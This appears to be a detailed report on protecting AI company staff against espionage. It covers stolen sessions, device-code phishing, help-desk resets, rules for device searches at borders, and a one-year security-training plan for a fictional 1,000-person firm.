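#### Stolen sessions

A security key protects sign-in, but malware can copy the session token afterwards. A key would not have protected the Axios maintainer's session once a trojan was running on his computer.

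Malware of this kind is common on home computers. Microsoft reported that on 13 March 2026, one run of a campaign offering a fake "Awesome AI Windows Plugin" targeted more than 66,000 devices with Vidar, a program that steals data. Most were probably consumer devices, and the victims probably came from free film-streaming sites. If an employee checks her work email on the family computer, malware that someone else in the house downloaded could steal her signed-in session.

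Microsoft also describes a criminal group, Storm-2755, that hijacked sessions at Canadian organisations and then searched for payroll staff and procedures. At an AI company, an intruder could search for research notes in the same way. Microsoft recommends phishing-resistant sign-in against this group. This should prevent attackers from stealing a session token through a fake sign-in page, but not from using malware to copy one from the victim's computer.

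#### Device codes and app approvals

Some devices, such as televisions, are awkward to type a password on. They show a short code instead, and the owner enters it on a phone or laptop and signs in there. Okta's *Device code phishing* explains how attackers misuse this:

1. The attacker starts a sign-in on his own computer and receives a code.
2. He sends Nadia the code with a pretext, perhaps that she needs it to join a meeting.
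3. She enters it on the genuine Microsoft page and signs in.
4. Microsoft issues the access tokens to the attacker's computer.

trackr.live's *Your Device Code Flow Alert Fires on Every az login*, a security practitioner's post, points out that tapping a hardware key works normally here, because the site is real. The old advice to check the web address makes things worse, since Nadia would check it and feel reassured.

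Microsoft's *Storm-2372 conducts device code phishing campaign* (2025) describes a group that had been using device code phishing against governments, charities and companies since August 2024. Huntress' *We Need to Talk About Device Code Phishing* reports that in February 2025 hackers posed as prominent people and built rapport with targets on WhatsApp, Signal or Teams before sending the code. It also describes a campaign that targeted 344 organisations in five countries from 2 March 2026.

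Okta cites a count by Push Security, another security company, showing that device-code attacks on Microsoft 365 users have risen fifteenfold since the start of 2026. Okta adds that some attackers have switched from adversary-in-the-middle pages to device codes. Better sign-in may have pushed them to switch, or they may have switched simply because criminals can now rent a ready-made service for device-code attacks.

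Okta, which sells a rival sign-in system, argues that Microsoft's design makes these attacks easier to run at scale. Whatever its motive, Okta is right in its main recommendation that companies block device-code sign-in and allow it only as an exception. Few AI researchers need it to sign in to televisions at work, but some command-line tools also use it, so the company should ask its engineers before switching it off.

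Approving a malicious app carries a similar risk, because a security key doesn't check whether an app is safe. Employees approved one in the phone campaign that North Carolina's IT department described. NIST's *Session Management* warns that an app's access can also last long after the employee logs out. A company can prevent most of this risk by letting only administrators approve new apps.

#### Weaker methods and help-desk resets

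A security key offers little protection if the site also accepts a texted code. The fake page can claim that keys are temporarily unavailable and ask Nadia to use a code instead. The company therefore has to switch off the weaker methods when it adds keys.

Registering an account's first key also carries a risk. Under NIST's rules, someone adding a new sign-in method must normally log in at the security level the new method will have, or at the highest level the account already supports if that is lower. If an account has only a password, that password is therefore enough to register the first key, and a thief who knows it could register their own. Handing out the first key in person, on an employee's first day, avoids this problem.

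People also lose keys, and if a help-desk worker can replace one after a short phone call, all the cryptography is irrelevant.

Attackers also pose as the help desk. They call employees on Microsoft Teams, or warn them in a chat that their account is about to be locked. By the end of June 2026, malicious Teams calls were nearly ten times as frequent as in mid-2025, according to Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026). The figure counts attempted attacks, and a growing share of the calls went unanswered or ended quickly. Still, an employee who picks up might install remote-control software or read out a device code, and a security key would not prevent either.

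#### Personal accounts and requests that need no login

An employer can't require a passkey on an employee's private email, and in 2024 attackers wrote to OpenAI staff at their private addresses as well as their work ones. But the employer can offer everyone a spare hardware key for private use and help setting it up. This costs little and protects the accounts that attackers use to reset passwords on other accounts.

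Many attackers never ask for a login. Microsoft reports that on 1 June 2026 an automated campaign reached more than 67,000 people in under three hours with emails that contained no malicious link or attachment. In some of them, the sender posed as the company's chief executive and asked for his salary to go to a new bank account. Someone who wants an unpublished training figure can also just ask for it in conversation at a conference.

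### Measures that support sign-in

Managed devices are computers that the company's IT staff control and maintain. If the company accepts logins only from these, an attacker who relays a password and code from his own server should fail, even if the employee has no security key. Managed laptops can also block unapproved software. The disadvantage is that employees can't check work email on their home computers, though much of the security benefit comes from blocking unmanaged computers like these.

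Short sessions limit how long a stolen token works. A thief who steals one at a random moment has, on average, half the session left, which is 15 days of a 30-day session or six hours of a 12-hour one. Six hours is still enough time to copy documents, and malware that stays on the computer can steal the next token too. NIST also warns that constant logins tempt people to find workarounds. It is therefore reasonable to reserve very short sessions for the most sensitive systems.

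Closing one session may leave others open, because the central login service and each application keep separate sessions. When an employee reports a stolen login, the security team has to cancel all of them and revoke access for any apps the attacker has approved.

A newer technique ties the token to a device. The browser has to keep proving that it holds a secret key stored on that computer, so a copied token is useless elsewhere. NIST still calls the main specification for this "emerging". The technique doesn't stop malware from working through the victim's own browser, and it doesn't help against device-code phishing, where the tokens are issued to the attacker's device.

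Account recovery needs identity checks at least as strong as the sign-in it replaces. NIST allows several methods, including recovery codes stored offline, a code sent to a trusted associate, and repeating part of the original identity check. The company must always notify the account holder, who then has a chance to object if someone else requested the recovery. NIST also advises encouraging people to have at least two ways to sign in, so a company should give everyone a second key and keep recovery for the rare person who loses both.

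Under strict recovery rules, an engineer who loses both security keys on a Friday evening may be locked out until Monday, when she can show her passport in person at the office. The company should decide in advance that this delay is acceptable, because the first person to demand an exception may be an executive, or someone impersonating one.

### Which measure helps against which approach

The table assumes that the company requires phishing-resistant sign-in and has switched off weaker methods. The training column is less certain than the sign-in column because most trials have tested only phishing emails.

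| Approach | What sign-in stops | What training may help with | What neither reliably stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake login page | Theft of a work login | Reporting the page so that others get a warning | Theft of a private account that still uses a password |
| Malicious attachment or fake AI download | Very little | Getting software only from its official source | Theft of files and sessions once the program runs |
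| Device code or app approval | Nothing | Refusing codes that someone else supplies | Access that lasts until someone cancels it |
| Fake recruiter with a coding test | Very little | Using a disposable machine | Malware in a test that someone runs on a real computer |
| Call to the help desk | Nothing, if a phone call is enough to replace a key | Following the identity checks | A rushed worker whose software lets him skip them |
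| Cloned voice or fake video meeting | Only the theft of a login through a fake page | Calling back on a known number | Harm from a payment or secret already handed over |
| Elicitation or a paid consultancy call | Nothing | Declining to discuss numbers and unpublished work | Remarks that nobody notices making |
| Honeypot | Use of a password without the key | Reporting requests for access or results | Secrets that someone chooses to share with a partner |
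| Theft of a laptop on a trip | New logins by a thief without the key and its PIN | Reporting the loss at once | Theft of whatever an unlocked laptop shows |
| Recruitment of a willing employee | Nothing | Colleagues' reports of specific acts, such as copying files | Deliberate disclosure of what the employee may already see |

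## How should AI staff protect themselves and their devices when travelling?

AI staff should travel with almost no data on their devices and use accounts that have very little access. A security key keeps strangers out of an account, but officials in some places can legally order travellers to unlock their laptops. If a laptop has nothing sensitive on it, its owner can comply without revealing anything sensitive.

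### What changes abroad

When an engineer travels, her laptop leaves the networks that she or her employer controls. It joins a hotel's network and sits for hours in a room that hotel staff can enter. Encryption hides most of what she sends, but whoever runs the network can still show her a fake login page or software update. A hotel safe offers little protection because the hotel can open it when guests forget the code.

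Hosts may also control a traveller's day by booking the car, asking visitors to leave phones outside a meeting, or adding a dinner where the traveller knows nobody. Most are being hospitable, but these arrangements can separate travellers from their devices and colleagues.

Local law may require hosts to help the state. The National People's Congress' *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) requires citizens and organisations to assist counterespionage work, and anyone questioned in an espionage investigation "may not refuse" to provide information. Its definition of espionage covers material "related to national security or interests", which could include some AI research.

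### What can officers demand at a border?

| | When officers can search a device | What refusing to unlock it can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| United States | At any time by hand; copying or analysing the contents with equipment needs reasonable suspicion or a national security concern | Officers keep the device; a foreigner may not get in |
| Mainland China | In counterespionage work, with approval from a senior local official; immigration officers can also demand data to check a traveller's identity and purpose | Seizure of the device, or a penalty for obstruction |
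| Hong Kong | In national security cases, normally with a magistrate's warrant | Up to a year in prison and a fine of HK$100,000 |
| United Kingdom | At ports, without suspicion, to find out whether someone is involved in terrorism or hostile activity for another state | Prosecution |

The British powers come from Schedule 7 to the Terrorism Act 2000 and Schedule 3 to the Counter-Terrorism and Border Security Act 2019. Away from the border, Part III of the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 lets the authorities demand a password by formal notice.

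#### The United States

*Border Search of Electronic Devices* (2026), a US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) directive that took effect on 1 January, sets the American rules. Officers can normally hold a device for five days, or longer with approval. They must treat business information as confidential and delete copies within 21 days unless they have grounds to keep them. The rules also apply to travellers leaving the country, which National Law Review notes is less well known. CBP says searches can reveal export-controlled information and stolen trade secrets, so an engineer flying out with training code could be questioned about it even if her employer approved her taking it.

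Device searches at the US border are rare. BGR's *5 New Devices CBP Can Search When Entering The US* gives 55,318 searches in the latest 12-month count, about a quarter of them involving Americans, up from 47,047 searches a year earlier. That is about one search per 7,600 travellers, based on the 419 million travellers that the law firm Steptoe gives for fiscal 2025. But officers don't choose people purely at random, so the average is a poor guide to an AI researcher's own chances.

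The courts have not settled how much suspicion officers need to search a phone. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project describes an appeals ruling, *US v. Alisigwe*, in which the majority called phone searches "routine" and one judge disagreed with that part of the ruling.

#### China and Hong Kong

China's Ministry of State Security says it is absurd to claim that officers check the phones of everyone who enters the country. CISTEC (2024), a Japanese organisation that advises exporters, translated the ministry's statement and the inspection procedures. Under these procedures, officers need an inspection notice or, in an emergency, a senior official's approval and a police card. Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the US government, relayed frequent travellers' anecdotes about spot checks by border police in *New rules let China's state security police check people's devices*.

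Both accounts could be true, because the ministry was describing its own officers and not the border police. Immigration officers have since gained a separate power to demand "electronic data" when they check a traveller's identity and reasons for travel. The power comes from rules in force since 15 September, which Sinocism translated as *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026).

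A US State Department alert (2026) warns that Hong Kong's password rule applies even to passengers changing planes. The Hong Kong government's *HKSAR Government strongly disapproves of misleading information and biased smear* replies that police cannot make random demands and normally need a warrant. The two are compatible because the alert concerns who can receive an order, while the government's statement concerns when police can give one.

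Hong Kong's power also covers more data than the American one. CBP forbids officers to deliberately open data stored only on remote servers, and requires them to disconnect the device from networks before searching it. The Hong Kong government's *2026 Implementation Rules for Amending the Implementation Rules for Article 43* (2026) applies to anything "accessible by means of the equipment". An empty laptop with a working login to the company's files could therefore expose those files in Hong Kong.

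### The procedure, step by step

1. **Decide whether to go.** A video talk, or a colleague who knows less, may do just as well, and no device policy protects what someone remembers. This step usually fails because the traveller has accepted the invitation before security hears about it. The company should also limit who can see itineraries, given the allegation that an OpenAI engineer searched for executives' Saudi travel plans.
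2. **Hold a briefing.** The traveller needs to know the local law, what she may discuss and whom to call. A generic slideshow the night before is useless. So is an order never to reveal a password, which could lead her to commit a crime in Hong Kong. The company should tell her to obey a lawful demand, not to lie, and to report it as soon as she safely can.
3. **Lend her a laptop and phone.** They should hold only what the trip requires, such as slides and tickets, so that a search or theft reveals little. The usual failure is that she also brings her own phone, with work email and years of messages on it.
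4. **Reduce her account access.** A temporary account should open only the mail and documents for the trip. Nobody, including the traveller, should be able to restore full access before she returns. Otherwise an urgent problem at work will persuade a helpful colleague to do it on the second day. China also blocks many Western services, so the company should check that the account will work there, or she will fall back on a private one.
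5. **Set simple rules for the trip.** She keeps the devices with her where possible, switches them off when she can't, and installs nothing that a hotel network offers. The same replies that work against elicitation at any conference work here. Politeness is the usual problem, because refusing a host's request feels rude.
6. **Hold a debriefing within a few days.** Security asks who wanted to know what, and whether anyone searched the devices or had them out of her sight. After a month she will have forgotten names, and if the conversation feels like an interrogation she will leave things out.
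7. **Inspect or wipe the devices.** If something suspicious happened, specialists should inspect them first, because wiping destroys evidence. Otherwise IT wipes them, closes the temporary account and replaces any password she typed. This fails when she connects the laptop to the office network to copy her photos before handing it back. Wiping may also leave malware in the parts of a device that start it up, so the company should retire a device that it seriously suspects.

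### A conference and a family visit

Suppose a researcher named Hanna Zhao works on unpublished training methods at an American AI company. She is a Chinese citizen with US permanent residence. A conference in Shanghai has invited her to speak, and she wants to spend the following week with her parents in Suzhou.

She would visit her parents this year anyway, so if she declined the conference, she would still face the risk and would travel without the company's help. However, the conference programme will announce her employer, subject and dates.

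The briefing should be frank about exit bans. China's Counterespionage Law allows the authorities to stop anyone suspected of espionage from leaving the country. They can stop a Chinese citizen merely because she might harm national security once abroad, and the 2026 regulation allows them to withhold the reasons. Foreigners can also face exit bans, for example as criminal suspects (CISTEC, 2026). If Hanna were stopped, American diplomats could do little for her because she is a Chinese citizen. The company should therefore agree in advance to find her a lawyer and keep paying her.

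If she had become an American citizen, she might need an invitation letter from her parents for her visa. The regulation makes whoever writes the letter responsible for its accuracy and requires them to help officials check it. The letter should then mention the conference as well as her visit to them.

Hanna decides to go and to speak only about a published paper. Her own phone is the hardest problem, because it holds both her work email and her family's group chat. She leaves it at home and buys a cheap phone for the chat. Putting the chat on the company's loan phone would be simpler, but it might expose her relatives' messages to her employer.

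On the second day, her hosts add a lunch to the schedule and ask guests to leave their phones with an assistant. She switches hers off before handing it over. That evening she tells the security team that the phone was out of her sight for two hours, and she stops using it.

While an employee is visiting Suzhou, a cousin who works in AI may ask about her job. She needs to report the conversation only if the cousin asks for something like unpublished results. If state security officers summon her, she should go and should not lie. Chinese law normally limits questioning to eight hours, or 24 in complicated cases. She can truthfully say that she cannot open her employer's files from China. But she still knows how the training method works, so before she leaves, the company must either accept the risk that she will reveal it or ask her not to go.

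She flies home directly instead of changing planes in Hong Kong. At the American border she unlocks the devices if asked. Berardi Immigration Law's *CBP Devices* warns that refusing a password can affect whether a non-citizen gets in. The next day she attends the debriefing and hands over the laptop and loan phone, still switched off.

### Where company rules end

An employer can decide where its devices go, what its accounts can access and who travels on business. It generally can't forbid a private holiday or demand a list of relatives, but it can stop employees from taking work laptops abroad on holiday and suspend their sensitive access until they return. The government also requires people with a security clearance to report private foreign travel, normally in advance.

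A company can also offer loan devices for private trips, and employees may accept if their managers don't learn where they are going. The company should not claim a right to inspect phones that employees buy for themselves.

Company policy does not override local law. The Hong Kong rules exempt someone who has a "reasonable excuse" for not giving a password, but an employee would be unwise to rely on her employer's handbook as that excuse. If officials pressure her parents, the company can offer advice and a lawyer, but it cannot protect them.

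### China's limits on its own AI experts

China has gone further than any American AI company is known to have. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The officials feared that travellers might reveal secrets or that the United States might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. Those who went anyway were told to report their plans before leaving and describe their meetings after returning, much like the briefing and debriefing above.

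In 2026, travel advice for some Chinese AI staff became a requirement to get approval. Bloomberg reported in May that top AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed permission to leave the country, according to 吳 (2026), in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*. In September it reported that the requirement now covered the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short holidays. Bloomberg's anonymous sources said that this was not a total ban, that the list would grow, and that it was unclear whether every restricted expert's family faced the same rule.

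The new regulation doesn't fully explain these controls. It allows an exit ban on technology grounds only for citizens who have broken export or technology rules, and it doesn't mention their families. Asia Times reads the regulation as an attempt to stop experienced engineers from taking know-how abroad, but *841 号令深度解读*, a law firm's analysis (Song and Guan, 2026), concludes that it creates no general requirement to get approval before leaving the country. The officials may be relying on the broader power in the Counterespionage Law, or on informal pressure.

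The case of Manus, a Chinese AI company, shows why Beijing worries. China reportedly barred its chief executive from leaving the country in March 2026, during a dispute over the company's sale to Meta. China eventually forced Meta to undo the $2 billion purchase, according to Internetua (2026). The article also relays Bloomberg's view that ambitious specialists may now emigrate early in their careers. If so, the travel controls could drive away some of the people they are meant to keep.

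No leading American AI company appears to have published its 2026 travel rules, so outsiders can't tell how many issue loan devices or restrict destinations.

### What the precautions cost

Travel limits can prevent useful meetings. In October 2026 a Beijing AI safety group visited San Francisco and talked with OpenAI employees about how countries might jointly slow advanced AI development, according to Focal News' *Chinese AI Safety Delegation Briefs OpenAI Staff in San Francisco* (2026). A blanket ban on such contact would protect some secrets but make that kind of cooperation harder.

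The burden falls most heavily on foreign-born staff. An American with no relatives abroad can easily skip a risky destination, while Hanna would have to give up seeing her parents. Non-citizens also have more to lose at the American border. A company can reduce the unfairness by basing its rules on employees' destinations and access, never on their birthplace, and by not holding family visits against them when it assigns projects.

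Little is known about whether loan devices prevent compromise. There seems to be no published trial comparing them with ordinary laptops, and inspecting returned devices provides only limited evidence. If a company inspects 200 devices and finds nothing, the true rate of compromise could still be as high as about 1.5% (the upper 95% confidence limit, roughly 3 ÷ 200). If inspections catch only half of all compromises, the limit rises to about 3%.

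The better argument for a loan device is that it limits the loss. Someone who copies Hanna's loan laptop gets only her slides and tickets, even if nobody detects the copying. That benefit depends on what she leaves at home, so a company with little money should remove data and account access from the device before paying for elaborate inspections.

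## What do AI companies teach their staff, and what should a programme contain?

Leading AI companies reportedly warn their staff about spies, sexual approaches and careless habits, but none appears to have published its course, how long it takes or any results. A company of 1,000 people could reasonably limit most employees' training to about an hour a year and focus the rest of its training on the few roles where a mistake would do the most harm.

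### What the companies reportedly do

The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026) summarises an October 2026 Wall Street Journal story about how AI companies try to keep secrets from spies. OpenAI's briefings reportedly use past cases, including a Russian operation that sent women with champagne to American diplomats' hotel rooms, then tried other women and men. Leading AI companies reportedly require staff to use privacy screens on public transport and to wipe whiteboards so that cleaners can't leak what was on them. Anthropic requires several employees to authorise access to core datasets. Since 2018 Google has used an AI system called Facade to look for suspicious patterns in what employees do and which documents they open.

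The summary gets the name and age of the arrested OpenAI engineer wrong. The German news agency dpa-AFX, in *Presse* (2026), and Internetua, which summarises a TechCrunch story, also report that OpenAI warns staff about such approaches. All three reports apparently rely on the same newspaper story, so they don't confirm one another. The evidence for Facade is better because Google's researchers described it in a 2024 paper. But Facade monitors staff rather than training them, and it had been running for years when, according to prosecutors, the Google engineer Linwei Ding stole AI trade secrets.

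The Financial Times reported in November on how companies divide up their offices. According to Constantin, OpenAI has turnstiles and "tented spaces", and separates private meeting rooms from public ones. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building closed to other staff, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. These details come from unnamed people familiar with each company's plans. On the record, OpenAI said only that it takes protecting its technology and people seriously. Anthropic told the newspaper that it vets staff strictly, controls access and monitors insider risk. In its securities filing, the company warns that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on employees after they join. None of these statements, as Constantin reports them, mentions training.

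Restricting information too tightly can keep it from staff who need it. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model in 2024, only staff cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office space, according to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. One person told the Financial Times, "You either had everything or nothing." SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the restrictions slowed work between teams, and that OpenAI later gave more people the information they needed.

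Security practice at AI companies has probably become stricter since 2024. That year Gladstone AI, a firm that advises American agencies, interviewed insiders at leading AI companies and told The Washington Times (2024) that some staff took their laptops to work at the nearest Starbucks. This too is an anecdote from unnamed sources, and Gladstone didn't name the companies.

Hiring figures, which Reuters compiled from Revelio Labs workforce data and Ma relays, give a clearer sign of change. Anthropic hired 14 people for counterintelligence work in 2025 and 33 in 2026 by mid-November. OpenAI's hires rose from nine to 22 over the same period, and Nvidia hired 16 in 2026. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. In May 2024, the news site Axios treated a single OpenAI advertisement for an insider-risk investigator as evidence that AI firms were paying attention (*Artificial intelligence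 experts are under cyberattack*). The companies' rapid growth may explain part of the increase. The figures don't show how many of the new staff teach colleagues and how many investigate them.

### What published guidance asks for

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, called for regular, compulsory information-security training for all employees, with strong passwords and proper system settings as example topics. Training on those topics would do little against a fake recruiter or a friendly stranger. Google DeepMind's framework defines its security goals using RAND's security levels and so leaves most of the detail to RAND.

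RAND puts little weight on training. Its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* recommends keeping the weights on a few monitored systems, giving fewer people access and running an insider-threat programme. Awareness training is not among its main recommendations, and RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic secrets gives it a similarly small role. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers also called for tighter limits on what employees can access after the recorder case.

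Defence contractors have much more specific duties. Section 117.12 of title 32 of the US federal regulations requires contractors to brief cleared employees before giving them access to classified information. The briefing must cover foreign intelligence threats, the duty to report and the security procedures for the employee's own job. Employees also learn how adversaries recruit insiders, and take refresher training every year. The rule sets no minimum number of training hours.

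An AI company should copy the timing of the first briefing, because an engineer who gets access in March and training in November has access for eight months without training. The annual refresher is harder to defend, since the hospital trial found no sign that a recent course protected people better than an old one.

### A one-year programme for 1,000 people

Suppose that Halden, the invented company where Nadia Ferris works, employs 1,000 people. It already requires phishing-resistant sign-in, which no amount of training can replace. Its security team plans the following year:

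| Element | Who takes part | Hours each | Total hours | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory course and four reporting drills | All 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | Judgement |
| Practice conversations | 360 researchers and engineers | 1 | 360 | One small trial |
| Release and account rehearsal | 60 of those 360, with the most powerful access | 1 | 60 | Incidents |
| Recruiter rehearsals | 25 recruiters | 2 | 50 | Incidents |
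| Assistant rehearsals | 15 executive assistants | 2 | 30 | Judgement |
| Help-desk rehearsals | 20 help-desk workers | 4 | 80 | Incidents |
| Executive rehearsals | 20 executives | 3 | 60 | Incidents |
| Trip briefing and debriefing | One traveller on each of 120 trips | 1 | 120 | Judgement |
| Publication briefing | Three authors of each of 40 papers | ¼ | 30 | Judgement |
| Total | | | 1,790 | |

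Most people therefore spend one hour a year on training, researchers and engineers spend two, and help-desk workers spend five, not counting briefings. These hours add up to about one full-time employee's working year. If an hour of staff time costs Halden $200, the programme costs about $358,000, plus the salaries of the people who run it. Two specialists at the salaries Ma reports would cost between $400,000 and $1 million. Halden could save money by having experienced recruiters and engineers lead some sessions. Whoever teaches should not also investigate employees, or people will be afraid to ask honest questions.

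#### The hour for everyone

The introductory course takes 40 minutes, and new employees complete it before they get access to anything sensitive. It covers which requests to check, what not to discuss outside the company, how to report an approach, and the company's promise not to punish honest mistakes. The other 20 minutes go to four short, announced drills in which everyone uses the report button.

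Trials give little reason to expect a longer general course to work better. The reason to have a general course at all is that employees can't follow a rule or use a reporting channel they have never heard of. After the first year only new employees need the course, so total training time falls by several hundred hours.

#### Practice for people with secrets or powerful access

In the practice conversations, a colleague plays a curious stranger and then tells the engineer what information they gave away. The MITRE trial supports practice with feedback, but only for written messages, so it is a guess that this also works for speech.

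The 60 people who can sign software, manage accounts or access the model weights also rehearse an attack like the one on the Axios library. One of them plays an engineer whose laptop an attacker controls. The others have to notice the unexpected release, lock the account and contact the second approver. The rehearsal will probably reveal faults in the system, such as an approver whom nobody can reach at night, as well as in people's habits.

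#### Rehearsals for four kinds of job

Recruiters practise with an applicant who avoids every request to meet in person, modelled on the North Korean workers who apply for remote jobs under false names. They also practise with someone who poses as a candidate to find out who works on which team.

In rehearsals, executive assistants take a call from a "hotel" confirming the chief executive's arrival, then one from a "board member" who wants the meeting papers sent to a new address. Public accounts of attacks on AI companies contain almost nothing about assistants, so these rehearsals are based on what assistants could give away. However, Aaron Brown, a former CIA officer, also told TechCrunch that nobody briefs company founders on counterintelligence, and Internetua's summary includes assistants and board members among the possible targets.

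The help desk gets the most practice because one worker there can undo everyone else's precautions. In 2025 the manufacturer Clorox sued its IT contractor Cognizant, alleging that help-desk workers had given a hacker passwords without checking who he was. Cognizant denied responsibility for the breach. At Halden, each help-desk worker gets one test call a quarter and discusses it afterwards.

Executives spend one hour practising a conversation with someone posing as an investor and another practising an urgent call in a colleague's cloned voice. They spend the third hour with the independent directors, going through which relationships and gifts they must disclose.

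#### Checking unusual requests

| Request | What the employee does first |
|---|---|
| Pay someone new or change bank details | Calls the requester on the number in the company directory and gets a second approval |
| Reset an account or replace a security key | Sees the person and their identity document at an office, or uses a recovery method set up earlier |
| Install something or run a command during a call | Leaves the call and gets any software from the company's own catalogue |
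| Send unpublished results or code to a new address | Calls the recipient on a known number and asks the project lead |
| Skip one of these checks | Refuses, whoever is asking |

The evidence for these rules comes from past incidents. The first rule would probably have stopped the Arup transfers, and the third would have protected the maintainer of Axios. No trial has measured how often busy people follow such rules, so Halden should build them into its software where it can.

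The rules should also help outsiders check messages that appear to come from Halden. Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* page lists a vulnerability form, rewards for finding flaws, an address for reporting safety problems and informal contact with researchers. None of these is specifically for someone like the policy analyst who got an email from a person posing as an Anthropic employee. Halden could add a public address where anyone can ask whether a message is genuine, and reply within a day.

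#### Briefings triggered by an event

Some warnings are most useful just before people need them. Travellers get a half-hour session before a sensitive trip and another afterwards. Before a paper comes out, its three most visible authors spend 15 minutes agreeing which details remain secret and what to say when someone asks about them at the poster session. They should also expect flattering emails from strangers and "corrected data" from someone claiming to be a co-author.

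The small Dutch telephone experiment gives this timing some weak support, since its training seemed to wear off within two weeks.

Halden also needs current examples for these briefings. *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that military investigators say they are helping companies guard against foreign spies, but that some executives call this help one-sided. Halden should accept official briefings but also collect its own examples from staff reports and other AI companies.

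### What to leave out

Halden can drop the long annual video and quiz, because controlled trials found little benefit. It can also drop lessons on spotting spelling mistakes or fake faces, and any ranking or punishment of people who fail phishing tests. It should also drop covert phishing tests of the whole company, unless a customer or regulator requires them.

The champagne story is memorable, but it would teach staff to expect an obvious seduction. Brown says that attackers usually aren't lovers and that friendship is the oldest method. A more useful, though less exciting, example would be a new friend who gradually moves from asking for introductions to asking for unpublished results.

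Some advice on screening staff also goes too far. Michael Evanoff, security chief at Verkada, which sells physical security equipment, recommends that companies important to national security use background and financial checks, social media reviews and sometimes a polygraph (Tuddenham, 2026, *Bodyguards aren't enough*). He also wants regular financial checks after hiring. American federal law bars most private employers from using polygraphs on applicants or staff. Regular financial checks on all 1,000 people would reveal many ordinary debts and discourage employees in trouble from asking for help. If Halden uses such checks at all, it should limit them to the 60 people with the most powerful access and take legal advice first.

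### Judging the programme after a year

Halden should measure how long the security team takes to act on a first report, how often the help desk makes every required check, and how many people can open each sensitive repository. Completion rates and quiz scores would only show that people attended and remembered the answers. Repository access has nothing to do with training, but cutting it may protect the company more than the whole course.

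Halden can draw only limited conclusions from so few test calls. If twenty help-desk workers each receive four calls and handle all 80 correctly, the true failure rate could still be nearly 4% (roughly 3 ÷ 80).

Halden can also test whether the practice conversations work. It asks for 200 volunteers from the 360 researchers and engineers, and randomly chooses half to practise in spring and half in autumn. In summer it sends each volunteer one harmless test approach and counts the reports. If 31% of the untrained group report it, as in the MITRE trial, two groups of 100 give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to about 50%. The MITRE group that practised did slightly better than 50%, so Halden could expect to detect a similar effect. It should also send some innocent messages to measure false alarms.

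The security team should decide before spring what result would end the practice conversations. Otherwise people who have spent a year running them will find reasons to continue. Dropping them would free 360 hours.

### Making executives follow the rules

Companies already spend heavily on protecting their leaders. Tuddenham reports that Nvidia spent nearly $4 million on Jensen Huang's security in fiscal 2026. Bodyguards can stop a physical attack, but they don't give the board a reason to ask about a chief executive's relationship with a customer. The FBI's briefings to Nvidia's leaders show that Brown's claim about founders is too sweeping, though an executive who gets a briefing may still not disclose what matters.

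Former FBI operative Eric O'Neill told Fortune that companies should give others a way to intervene when the boss won't listen. At Halden, the head of security can therefore go straight to the independent directors, and the chief executive can't dismiss her without their agreement. Executives disclose conflicts of interest to the same directors, who also see every exception an executive requests. An executive who misses a rehearsal loses access to sensitive systems until he completes it, and the same rule applies to engineers.

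Staff will judge these rules by what happens when they refuse an order. Once a year, with the chief executive's written consent, a tester should imitate his voice and demand that the help desk skip a check. If the worker refuses, the real chief executive should call to thank her. If she gives in, he should ask why she thought refusing would get her into trouble.
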